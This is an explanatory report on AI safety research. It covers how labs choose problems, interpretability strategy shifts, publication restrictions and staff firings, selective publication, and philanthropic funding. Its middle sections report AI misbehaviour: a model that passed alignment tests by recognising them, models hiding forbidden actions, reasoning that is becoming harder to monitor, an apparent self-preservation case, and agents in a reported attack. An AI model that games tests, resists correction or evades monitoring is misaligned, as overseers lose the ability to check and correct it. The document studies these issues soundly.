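All of these categories concern how to build a safe model. Strauss and colleagues also looked for research on what happens when people use models. They searched the titles and abstracts of generative AI papers for words connected with high-risk uses and harms, such as medicine, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. They found matches in only 4% of the five companies' papers and 6% of the six universities' papers.

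Dividing their counts by each group's total number of papers shows where the two differ.

| Subject | Companies, papers per 1,000 | Universities, papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
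| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Relative to their output, the companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as the universities and about misinformation a third as often. This fits the product-needs explanation, because customers notice when a chatbot makes things up, while much of the harm from misinformation falls on people who never bought the product. The lower rows contain too few papers to compare, and the companies' figure for persuasion, flattery and addiction comes from only six.

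Keyword searches miss many relevant papers. A study of lonely people who grow attached to a chatbot, for example, might never use the word "addictive". Still, it is striking that Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction or on relationships with chatbots, although Character.AI already faced lawsuits over bots that had allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the labs' limited research on everyday use to both commercial incentives and a belief in existential risk. A company has little reason to publish evidence that could help someone sue it. Researchers who fear an AI takeover tend to see the model as the danger, so they study the model rather than its customers. Because both motives discourage research on everyday use, it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

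The division also exists in the wider field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared papers on AI safety with papers on AI ethics. The ethics papers dealt mainly with the social effects of AI in use, such as bias, and gave more attention to labour and the environment. The safety papers dealt with models and algorithms, and most interpretability methods appeared almost only in those papers. A safety team that ignores hiring discrimination may therefore be following the habits of its field more than the interests of its employer.

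Universities did only slightly better, at 6%, but the labs' position can limit this research outside the companies as well as inside. The companies hold the records of how people use their models, and without those records a professor can't easily find out whether a chatbot gradually makes its users more extreme. The similar figures therefore don't show that the labs' incentives make little difference.

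The labs have recently done more research on how their models affect people. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes a team that studies Claude's effects on people's wellbeing, reasoning and relationships. Nearly 81,000 users took part in the team's interview study, published in March 2026, and the team has released a dataset for independent researchers. DeepMind has added harmful manipulation to the dangers its safety framework covers. This work partly answers the criticism that the labs neglect such research, although the companies still choose which data to share, and Anthropic's team also uses its findings to improve the product.

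### Two labs change course

Shah and Farquhar describe a change in how DeepMind's safety team chooses problems. The team used to favour conceptual approaches that might work on superintelligent systems. It avoided problems that were current priorities for Gemini because they took a lot of effort and seemed "poor analogies for future risks". The Deep Alignment group, which works with Gemini's developers, now looks for projects on current models that should still be useful for future systems.

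They give three reasons:

- Today's models are probably similar enough to the ones that will greatly speed up AI research for progress on alignment to carry over.
- Early choices may have lasting effects. Models currently reason in language that people can read, for example, and how developers train them now may determine whether that continues.
- AI may advance so quickly that Gemini models from the near future will themselves drive AI research, in which case those models need to be aligned.

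In one project, the group trains models on synthetic documents to instil good principles. This could make Gemini's successor safer and also a better product.

DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar turn, partly because it was disappointed with sparse autoencoders, its main method for much of 2024 and the kind of tool used to find GPT-4o's "toxic persona" feature. The team had measured progress by how accurately such features could reproduce a model's activations, but later realised it didn't know how much a lower error mattered. It learned more from practical tests. For instance, the researchers had predicted that a probe built from a few of these features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this mostly proved false.

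In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team would instead work directly on problems that matter for making AGI safe and check its progress on measurable tasks. It didn't rule out that the original goal might be achievable with more time.

Its main example came from Anthropic. On the company's usual alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical answer in order to pass. Researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it while the model ran, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

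A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change in priorities. It had long aimed to explain a neural network completely by dividing it into understandable parts and showing how they work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some newer basic research on how models think.

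Lindsey's reasons are mostly about what current models do. Some have attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. A model's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to that thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

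*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in May, is an example of this kind of research. It describes a tool in which one copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to recreate the activation from the description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the recreation as close as possible, so the description has to hold as much of the original information as it can. They used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

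The method helps with audits but doesn't explain how the network works. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given description, and that the describing model can make things up. More generally, it argues that when researchers judge methods by a score, the methods that score well survive, whether or not they produce understanding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly address this objection by checking their case studies with other methods, but an auditor who is short of time may skip those checks.

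### Will methods for today's models still work later?

Safety research on current models could be worthwhile even if its methods wouldn't work on a superintelligence. If AI systems soon do most AI research, they could do most alignment research as well. People would then only need to align the first generation of these systems well enough to trust its help with the next. Carlsmith (2025) calls this idea "AI for AI safety" and gives it an important role in *Giving AIs safe motivations*.

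Carlsmith also identifies the main difficulty, which is that developers can't simply test a model on "dangerous inputs", situations in which a model that went rogue could succeed. They can test it in safe situations as often as they like, and a product that behaves well with millions of customers gives plenty of evidence about those. But the method that made it behave well still has to work the first time the model has a real chance to escape, and a model that could recognise the chance would be more capable than most of those the method was tested on.

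Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), says in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. If he is right, success with today's models is weak evidence of progress on the hard part of the problem, because that part may not arise in them.

The Sonnet 4.5 case supports both sides. A set of alignment tests stopped working once the model could recognise them, as critics of product-focused research would predict. But Anthropic discovered this because it was working on its newest model, and interpretability researchers partly repaired the tests. Someone who had worked only on theory probably would not have noticed the problem or had a fix ready.

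Monitoring a model's written reasoning is another useful test. DeepMind argues for relying on it because a model can solve an easy problem without writing anything down but needs to write out its reasoning for a hard one. A dangerous plan would usually be hard, so the model should have to reason through it in writing that people can read. But as models improve, they can solve harder problems without written reasoning. Lindsey's evidence from Mythos 5.2 suggests that this is already happening, and a plan that needs written reasoning today may not need it in a year or two.

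DeepMind researchers have developed a measure of how much step-by-step reasoning a given type of network could do without writing it down, and they expect to rely on AI control if written reasoning stops being informative. A method that eventually stops working can still be useful if it lasts until a better one is available. Lindsey reports a more worrying problem, that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If training doesn't carry over reliably between situations for the same model, there is less reason to expect it to carry over to a more capable one.

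The second of DeepMind's three reasons is the safest. If a choice made now could permanently make models' reasoning unreadable, that choice is worth studying however different future models turn out to be. The first reason depends on future models resembling current ones, which nobody can check in advance. The third depends on timing. Recent progress has made it more plausible, but it supports urgent work on current models only if that work can succeed.

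Together they justify moving many researchers to current models, though not nearly all of them. DeepMind hasn't made so complete a shift. Its staff still work on debate, though most of the recent experiments are unpublished. They have also made progress on a theoretical weakness in debate, which is that a dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard ones so that nobody can find the false step. In DeepMind's new version, the opponent gives a probability for each step, and the dishonest debater has to say which probability is wrong. They can't, because the confusion they created affects them too.

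The overall bet still depends on how hard alignment is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks highly of Anthropic's prospects if the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods. If they are much harder than that, he thinks things look "rather grim for everyone".

### Have outside groups narrowed in the same way?

Several groups without a product did not resist the turn towards near-term work, which is evidence against commercial incentives as its cause. MIRI had no customers when it lost hope in its mathematical theory. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the nonprofit Redwood Research, has written that he spends most of his time thinking about "relatively cheap interventions that AI companies could implement".

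There was also a technical case against ambitious interpretability. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, now thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him. Nanda sees no way to understand deeply and reliably what an AI is thinking. One reader of DeepMind's announcement had doubted the approach for years and had left it out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems for that reason. When people reach such a conclusion independently of a lab, that is good evidence that the lab's incentives are not the whole explanation.

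But much of the outside field isn't independent of the labs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* urges researchers in industry and academia to follow DeepMind's example, and Shah and Farquhar believe DeepMind's change of strategy significantly influenced interpretability research elsewhere. DeepMind staff have also advised dozens of outside projects. If a doctoral student drops sparse autoencoders because DeepMind did, the student's choice isn't further evidence that DeepMind was right.

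Another reader of the announcement saw a broader loss of ambition and argued that planning for impact within ten years steers people away from fundamental science. The reader's examples were Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, which could greatly reduce the danger without "solving" alignment. Both sides were describing the whole field, not just the companies.

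Universities have their own biases. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that AI security research may reward people more for breaking systems than for protecting them. Its evidence is the papers cited in 37 reviews of AI security, so the pattern may partly reflect what the reviewers chose to cite. If the argument is right, moving research from labs to universities would replace a bias towards useful products with a bias towards attacks.

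The shift is also far from complete outside the labs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) aims to explain neural networks, a goal close to the one that DeepMind's and Anthropic's teams have set aside, and ARC can pursue it without having to show results in the next model.

Technical disappointment is a good explanation for why the labs' teams dropped their older projects, but a weaker one for what they took up next. A team that loses faith in sparse autoencoders could study multi-agent risks, look for a safer alternative to deep learning, or investigate how chatbots affect lonely people. DeepMind's interpretability researchers instead helped build probes for Gemini, and Anthropic's began to audit Claude and investigate its misbehaviour. These choices make sense for people who work beside the developers of Gemini and Claude, and someone at a university would have had little opportunity to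 make them.

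## What lab researchers may publish

A lab influences which problems its safety researchers study and decides whether they can publish their results. The three main frontier labs publish a good deal of safety research, including some results that embarrass them. But former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described reviews that delay or stop papers, partly for commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell how many findings go unpublished.

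### From experiment to publication

Suppose a team finds that a new training method makes a model better at coding but also more likely to hide its mistakes. The team submits a draft paper for pre-publication review, in which other people at the company decide whether and when it may appear. A research manager might object that the paper would show competitors how the company trains its models, and a security engineer might object that it would help attackers. A lawyer might worry about a lawsuit, and the communications staff might worry about bad press.

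The labs disclose little about how they settle such objections, so most accounts come from people who have left. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (October 2024), Brundage wrote that OpenAI now reviewed its work from so many angles that he struggled to publish on every subject he cared about. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy and thought some limits were reasonable for a company, so he is a fairly credible critic. But he worked mainly on policy, and he thought policy research had more to gain than safety research from moving outside the labs.

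Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

If the reviewers don't approve the full paper, they can ask for cuts, postpone it, or allow a short version in the next model's system card. A system card is quick to publish and describes the actual product, but it is usually a poor substitute for a paper. It may give the rate at which a model misbehaved without the prompts or training details another researcher would need to repeat the test.

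Much of the labs' research probably goes unpublished without anyone objecting to its publication. Shah and Farquhar write that most of their team's work on safeguards for Google's models is unpublished, and that their recent experiments on debate have not come out "yet". They don't mention anyone blocking publication. Researchers busy preparing the next model may not have time to write a paper, but outsiders can't see the work in either case.

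### Google DeepMind's six-month embargo

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Authors now needed several approvals, as *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) also reports, and some papers had to wait six months. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes the delayed papers as strategically sensitive papers on generative AI.

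DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community.

The embargo seems to have been aimed at methods that competitors could copy, so a study of debate or of an open-weight model might not be covered. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the scientists also complained that DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others. This complaint matters more for safety because safety researchers look for weaknesses in their employer's models, so a rule against making those models look bad could easily apply to their papers.

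DeepMind had also reportedly held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If it had only wanted to look better than its competitors, it would have published that research. Perhaps it feared that OpenAI would publish weaknesses in DeepMind's models in return, or wanted to avoid helping people attack a widely used product. Either way, selective publication can make the whole industry look safer, not just the company withholding the research.

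A lab with strict publication rules could also lose researchers. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced engineering hires that the data company Zeki tracked in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but its share had fallen to 18.6% by 2025–26. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have contributed. They were probably not the main cause, because the current and former staff who spoke to Nolan blamed competitors' pay, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. A quarter of those who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, neither of which is an obvious choice for someone who wants to publish everything. By January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described keeping research private as a trend across AI companies.

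### OpenAI's economic research

The best-documented dispute over unwelcome findings is about AI's effect on jobs. In December 2025 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing research on the economic harm AI could do. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, had left the company that September. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of his team had left.

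OpenAI denied suppressing anything and said it had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects. But he wrote that because OpenAI was also putting AI into the world, people expected it to "take agency for the outcomes".

Kwon's message could mean that OpenAI should try to fix the problems it finds, which is reasonable, or that a finding can't be published until the company has a solution, which is more worrying. The reporting lines give some reason for concern. Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer and a veteran of political damage control, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. A manager responsible for the company's reputation has a conflict of interest when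 a study predicts that the company's product will put people out of work.

This dispute was about economics, and most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources, so it doesn't show that OpenAI treats alignment papers the same way. Cunningham now works at METR, where that expertise is at least still available to independent research.

### What people may say after they leave

Former employees may be the only people able to tell outsiders about research that a lab didn't publish. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that forbade them from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. According to the Vox journalist whom Willison (2024) quotes, anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars.

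OpenAI dropped the terms within about a week of Vox's report. It released most former employees from their promise not to disparage the company, except where the promise was mutual, and told them that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not. Kwon apologised for the distress (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). Altman said the policy was one of the few things that had "genuinely embarrassed" him in running the company (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson*, 2024).

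The threat may have worked without OpenAI ever carrying it out, since few people would risk that much money to test it. After OpenAI withdrew the threat, former staff could criticise the company, but they still had a duty to keep its secrets. A former employee who says that OpenAI neglects safety may therefore be unable to share the unpublished experiment that convinced them.

### The dismissals of October 2026

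Researchers also share findings informally, long before a paper exists, which can be risky, as a dispute at OpenAI showed. On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information and broke its policies (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

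Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had also asked METR to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that it had fired him for how he communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote, "Talking to METR was my job."

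A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They write that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was making up the rules as it went along. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and checked with his managers. OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, which was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had permission to use the account for recruiting, later asked the IT department to remove her access, and, when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, reported it within minutes.

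OpenAI rejected this account and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It has not described the violations in detail, but it told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. This suggests that the work with the evaluator was at least part of the complaint, although OpenAI did not link the firings to METR when it spoke to Forlini. METR declined to comment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

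The main disagreement is over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI calls them "clear", while Korbak and colleagues say that conduct considered normal one month became grounds for dismissal the next. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the policies and what the three shared. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and METR itself depends on labs trusting that confidential material will stay confidential. But if careful employees can't tell what they may discuss, they will probably share less than the rules allow.

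OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, including one to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. Publishing those rules would take little effort and would help more than another assurance that the company welcomes criticism.

In an earlier case, in 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, then on its safety staff, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo could not establish what the two had leaked (*OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*).

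### Unflattering results the labs did publish

The labs do release some information that makes them look bad. OpenAI researchers explained how narrow training could turn GPT-4o malicious. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score on its alignment tests depended partly on the model recognising the tests. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research examine its records of the Hugging Face attack, and their report revealed much about the attack's scale and how badly the agents had behaved.

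DeepMind's safety team has also published several disappointing results. The team found that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised a test, because it interpreted the test as one of strategic skill. The team has also explained why a simple way of filtering training data fails to make models safer, and why it is hard to tell whether a deception detector works.

These examples rule out a blanket ban on publishing bad news, but they can't show what fraction of it is published. In another published case, the team investigated a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself and traced the behaviour to ambiguous instructions. That reassuring explanation may well be correct, but a reader would want to know how many such investigations the lab carried out and whether any of the others reached more worrying conclusions.

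### Good reasons to withhold a finding

Some findings should stay private, at least for a while. Publishing a new jailbreak before the company has fixed it would help attackers. Records of real conversations can expose users' private lives. Some safety research also helps people build more capable models, as Larsen feared Anthropic's interpretability work would.

Even the three researchers OpenAI dismissed saw a use for secrecy. In September 2026, *The Information* reported on a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that raised concerns about monitoring. The researchers deny being the source and say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models that nobody can monitor. They don't explain how, but one plausible explanation is that competitors who learn of a powerful technique may hurry to copy it before any agreement exists.

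Competition is a weaker reason to withhold a safety result, because the public benefits when other labs copy a good safeguard. It can still be a legitimate reason, since a full account of why a model became deceptive may have to describe how the company trained it. But the company could often remove that description and still report how frequently the model deceived people. If it withholds the frequency too, it probably has some reason besides protecting its training method.

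### How selection distorts the record

Even fairly mild selection of results can mislead readers. If a lab obtains ten results favourable to its models and ten unfavourable ones, then publishes nine of the first and four of the second, 69% of its published results will be favourable, compared with 50% of all its results. Every paper could still be accurate, and the lab could cite the four unfavourable ones as proof of its candour.

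Selective publication multiplies the odds of a favourable result by the ratio of the two publication rates. Here the lab publishes 90% of favourable results and 40% of unfavourable ones, so the ratio is 2.25, and true odds of 1 to 1 become 2.25 to 1. Readers therefore see a favourable share of 69%. They could work out the true share if they knew the ratio, but only the lab knows it. If the lab had published both kinds at the same rate, a published share of 69% would mean a true share of 69%. If it had published favourable results at five times the rate of unfavourable ones, the true share would be only 31%.

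Delay has a similar but temporary effect. Suppose the lab gets ten favourable and ten unfavourable results every six months, publishes the favourable ones at once and holds the others back for six months. After a year, readers have seen 20 favourable and 10 unfavourable results, or 67% favourable. After five years, the favourable share falls to 53%. But at any moment, readers have seen none of the unfavourable results from the latest six months, which in AI may cover the only models that still matter.

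### What drug research shows

Medical researchers have measured this kind of bias unusually well because American drug companies have to register trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if they want to use them to get a drug approved. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared 74 registered trials with what appeared in journals. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive and 36 negative or questionable. Companies published all but one of the positive trials. They left 22 of the others unpublished, published 11 in articles that made them look positive, and published only three in articles that agreed with the FDA's judgment.

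| | Favourable | Unfavourable | Favourable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary lab, all results | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Imaginary lab, published results | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Antidepressant trials, all | 38 | 36 | 51% |
| Published trials, as the FDA judged them | 37 | 14 | 73% |
| Published trials, as the articles presented them | 48 | 3 | 94% |

The hypothetical lab reports its results slightly more honestly than the real drug companies did. Leaving out trials raised the share of trials reported as favourable from 51% to 73%, and flattering descriptions raised it further to 94%. Counting the unfavourable results a lab publishes would miss the bias from flattering descriptions.

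The pattern extends beyond antidepressants. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of many such comparisons by Lundh and colleagues, found that studies paid for by drug and device makers reported favourable results about 27% more often than other studies. Standard measures of study quality did not explain the difference. One possible reason is that companies can choose a weak rival drug for comparison, which favours their own product even if the study is well run.

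### The comparison with tobacco

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compare large technology companies with the tobacco industry, which funded academic research for decades while disputing the dangers of smoking. They argue that both industries used research funding to appear responsible, influence universities and the questions academics asked, and find sympathetic experts. At four leading universities, more than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

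In tobacco research, conclusions were strongly associated with funding. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) found that 94% of reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties concluded that passive smoking was harmless, compared with 13% of other reviews.

Abdalla and Abdalla show that technology companies have opportunities to influence research similar to those tobacco companies had, but not that their influence has had similar effects. They studied grants to professors, and a lab's own researchers depend on the company far more than a professor with one corporate grant does. But readers can see whom lab researchers work for and discount their claims accordingly.

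It is also harder to say which results favour an AI company. A drug maker wants its drug to work, and a cigarette maker wanted smoking to look safe. An AI lab that reports alarming behaviour in its own model may win trust, support its case for regulation, or advertise how powerful the model is. Anthropic's reputation rests partly on such reports. Labs could therefore be biased towards publishing dramatic results or problems they have just solved, leaving dull results and unsolved problems unpublished.

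Outsiders can also repeat many AI experiments cheaply on released models, whereas a clinical trial can cost millions and take years. That should limit errors in the published record about models that anyone can use. For internal models, the problem is worse than in medicine, because no regulator holds a complete list of the experiments. The drug evidence makes selective publication at the labs quite likely, but nobody can estimate its extent by applying the 27% or the 94% to AI research.

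### What would reveal selective publication

A public register of planned studies would let outsiders see which studies labs planned but never published. Labs can't sensibly register every quick experiment, but they could register the main safety tests for each new model before running them. If the details were secret, an independent body could hold them until the model's release.

In the example, a register would show that the lab had carried out 20 studies and published 13. The favourable share of all 20 could be anywhere from 45%, if all seven missing results were unfavourable, to 80%, if all seven were favourable. Readers would at least know not to trust the 69%, and could ask about the missing seven.

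Registration seems to have made a large difference to published results in medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by the American government. Of those published before 2000, when registration became standard, 57% showed a significant benefit, compared with 8% of later ones. Treatments and rival therapies had also changed, so registration may not explain the whole drop. These trials were publicly funded, which suggests that independent researchers need registers too.

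Outside researchers who try to replicate a published result can show that it doesn't hold up, or that the lab described it too generously. They are less likely to find results the lab never mentioned, unless they happen to study the same question. Replication also requires the lab to keep the model available and to describe the test in enough detail to repeat it.

A disclosure law could force the labs to report some results. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. This makes it harder to omit the subject, but companies can still choose what to emphasise in a summary. Disclosure also depends on enforcement. American law requires many clinical trials to report their results within a year of finishing, yet *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results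 on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that only 41% did so on time and 64% at all.

Employees would often be the first to notice that a company had broken such a law. In June 2024, current and former lab staff complained publicly about the restrictive agreements that had kept people quiet (Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*). They argued in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws gave too little protection, because they cover illegal acts and much of what worried the signatories was legal. SB 53 partly addresses this by protecting employees responsible for managing serious safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It would do much less for a researcher whose company had shelved a paper because the findings made its product look unreliable.

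## Philanthropic money for research outside the labs

Researchers who want to choose their own problems and publish without a company's approval need funding from outside the labs. For nonprofits, most of that funding has come from one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Its grants for technical safety research fell between 2022 and 2024, then more than tripled in 2025. The fall is some evidence that funders lost interest in technical work, but there is little evidence that they moved the money to governance.

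### Where Coefficient Giving's money went

The best evidence of the fall comes from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, which examined the foundation's public grant records during 2024. It split the grants filed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" into policy and non-policy, then divided the non-policy grants by subject. This sorting relied mostly on the name of each grant, and the author expected some mistakes. The non-policy group also included forecasting and field-building, so it was broader than technical research.

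By this count, technical grants other than evaluations fell 83% in two years. Evaluations and benchmarks made up 68% of the $28 million in technical grants the foundation had made so far in 2024. The foundation's own totals cover later years.

| Year | Technical grants without evaluations, outside count | Technical grants, foundation's total | Wider safety portfolio | Technical share of portfolio |
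|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million | – | – | – |
| 2023 | $43.4 million | – | – | – |
| 2024 | $10.8 million (projected) | $46 million | $168 million | 27% |
| 2025 | – | $157 million | $351 million | 45% |
| 2026 | – | – | over $1 billion (expected) | – |

The technical totals come from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The portfolio totals come from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), which describes them as covering "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding". Neither document gives a separate total for governance, and it is unclear whether the portfolio includes governance grants.

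The projection for 2024 was too low. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* puts technical grants for the year at roughly $50 million, including about $25 million for benchmarks that test AI agents. If the total was instead $46 million, $21 million remains for other technical work. With either total, the foundation gave about twice as much as the analysis projected, and the drop since 2022 was closer to 60 to 66%. This may still overstate the drop, because the 2022 figure includes field-building.

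The analysis gives no totals for policy grants, so the fall in technical grants doesn't show that money moved to governance. The foundation attributes the fall to trouble hiring qualified senior people and disappointment with what its earlier technical grants had achieved. In 2024 Ajeya Cotra, who had managed the technical grants, decided to concentrate on tracking AI capabilities. The foundation looked for a senior outsider with long technical experience, failed to find one, and gave her former job to Peter Favaloro late that year. It later called its rate of technical spending "too slow".

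Favaloro had described the same shortage of grantmakers in an online discussion. He added that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. So some of the shortfall came from a lack of strong proposals, though a funder with more staff could have helped researchers write better ones.

By early 2025, the foundation sounded more discouraged about policy than about technical work. It reported that politicians had shown less appetite for AI safety measures in 2024 than in 2023 and that opposition had become better organised, while technical research had been "increasingly fruitful". The best evidence that it nonetheless lost confidence in technical work is its disappointment with past grants.

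The shift towards evaluations is much clearer. Anyone who classes evaluations as governance, as Aschenbrenner did, could fairly say that most of the foundation's technical money had moved to governance by 2024. The grant analysis includes a related complaint that evaluations might give people an excellent understanding of when dangerous systems emerge without stopping anyone from building them.

The trend reversed in 2025, when technical grants grew 3.4-fold and the rest of the portfolio grew by 59%, from $122 million to $194 million. A broader outside estimate in *AI safety funder bulletin* puts the foundation's public AI safety grants that year at $400 million. On that basis, technical work received 39%, and the other $243 million went to governance, security, field-building and everything else. The foundation's undisclosed grants could change these shares.

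The total for 2026 will be far higher. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. It hasn't said how much of the year's total is technical, but three grants give a rough minimum: $160 million to a new alignment group called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, and $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Together they exceed all the technical grants of 2025, even without the part of Resolution's money that is conditional. (These are commitments, and the groups will spend the money over several years.)

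Few people expected growth on this scale. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* extrapolated the trend in the foundation's earlier grants and projected $105 million for all its AI work in 2025. The actual 2025 portfolio was more than three times as large.

### The smaller funders

Other funders are growing too, but most are small by comparison. The bulletin's estimates cover all AI safety work, including governance. Many are best guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because funders give through one another.

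| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

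Coefficient Giving accounts for 74% of the 2025 total and 57% of the expected 2026 total, so the field's reliance on it should fall if the other funders meet expectations. The figure for Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors, is simply double what it moved in the first half of the year.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes closest to preferring governance. Its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, whose stated priorities include liability laws, certification of data centres and speed limits on AI development. He also wants to fund safety specifications and controls built into hardware, which are at least partly technical. The fund made 89 grants in 2025, but the bulletin doesn't divide them by subject, so it can't be used to track changes over time.

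The Long-Term Future Fund gives only about $3 million a year, according to the bulletin, but it matters more than its size suggests because it makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. It used to pay out more, has not published a report on its payments for a long time, and warns applicants of delays while it reorganises. An independent researcher who needs a year's salary may therefore find money harder to get in 2026 than before, although the field as a whole has more money than ever. Manifund, which can approve small grants within days, fills some of that gap.

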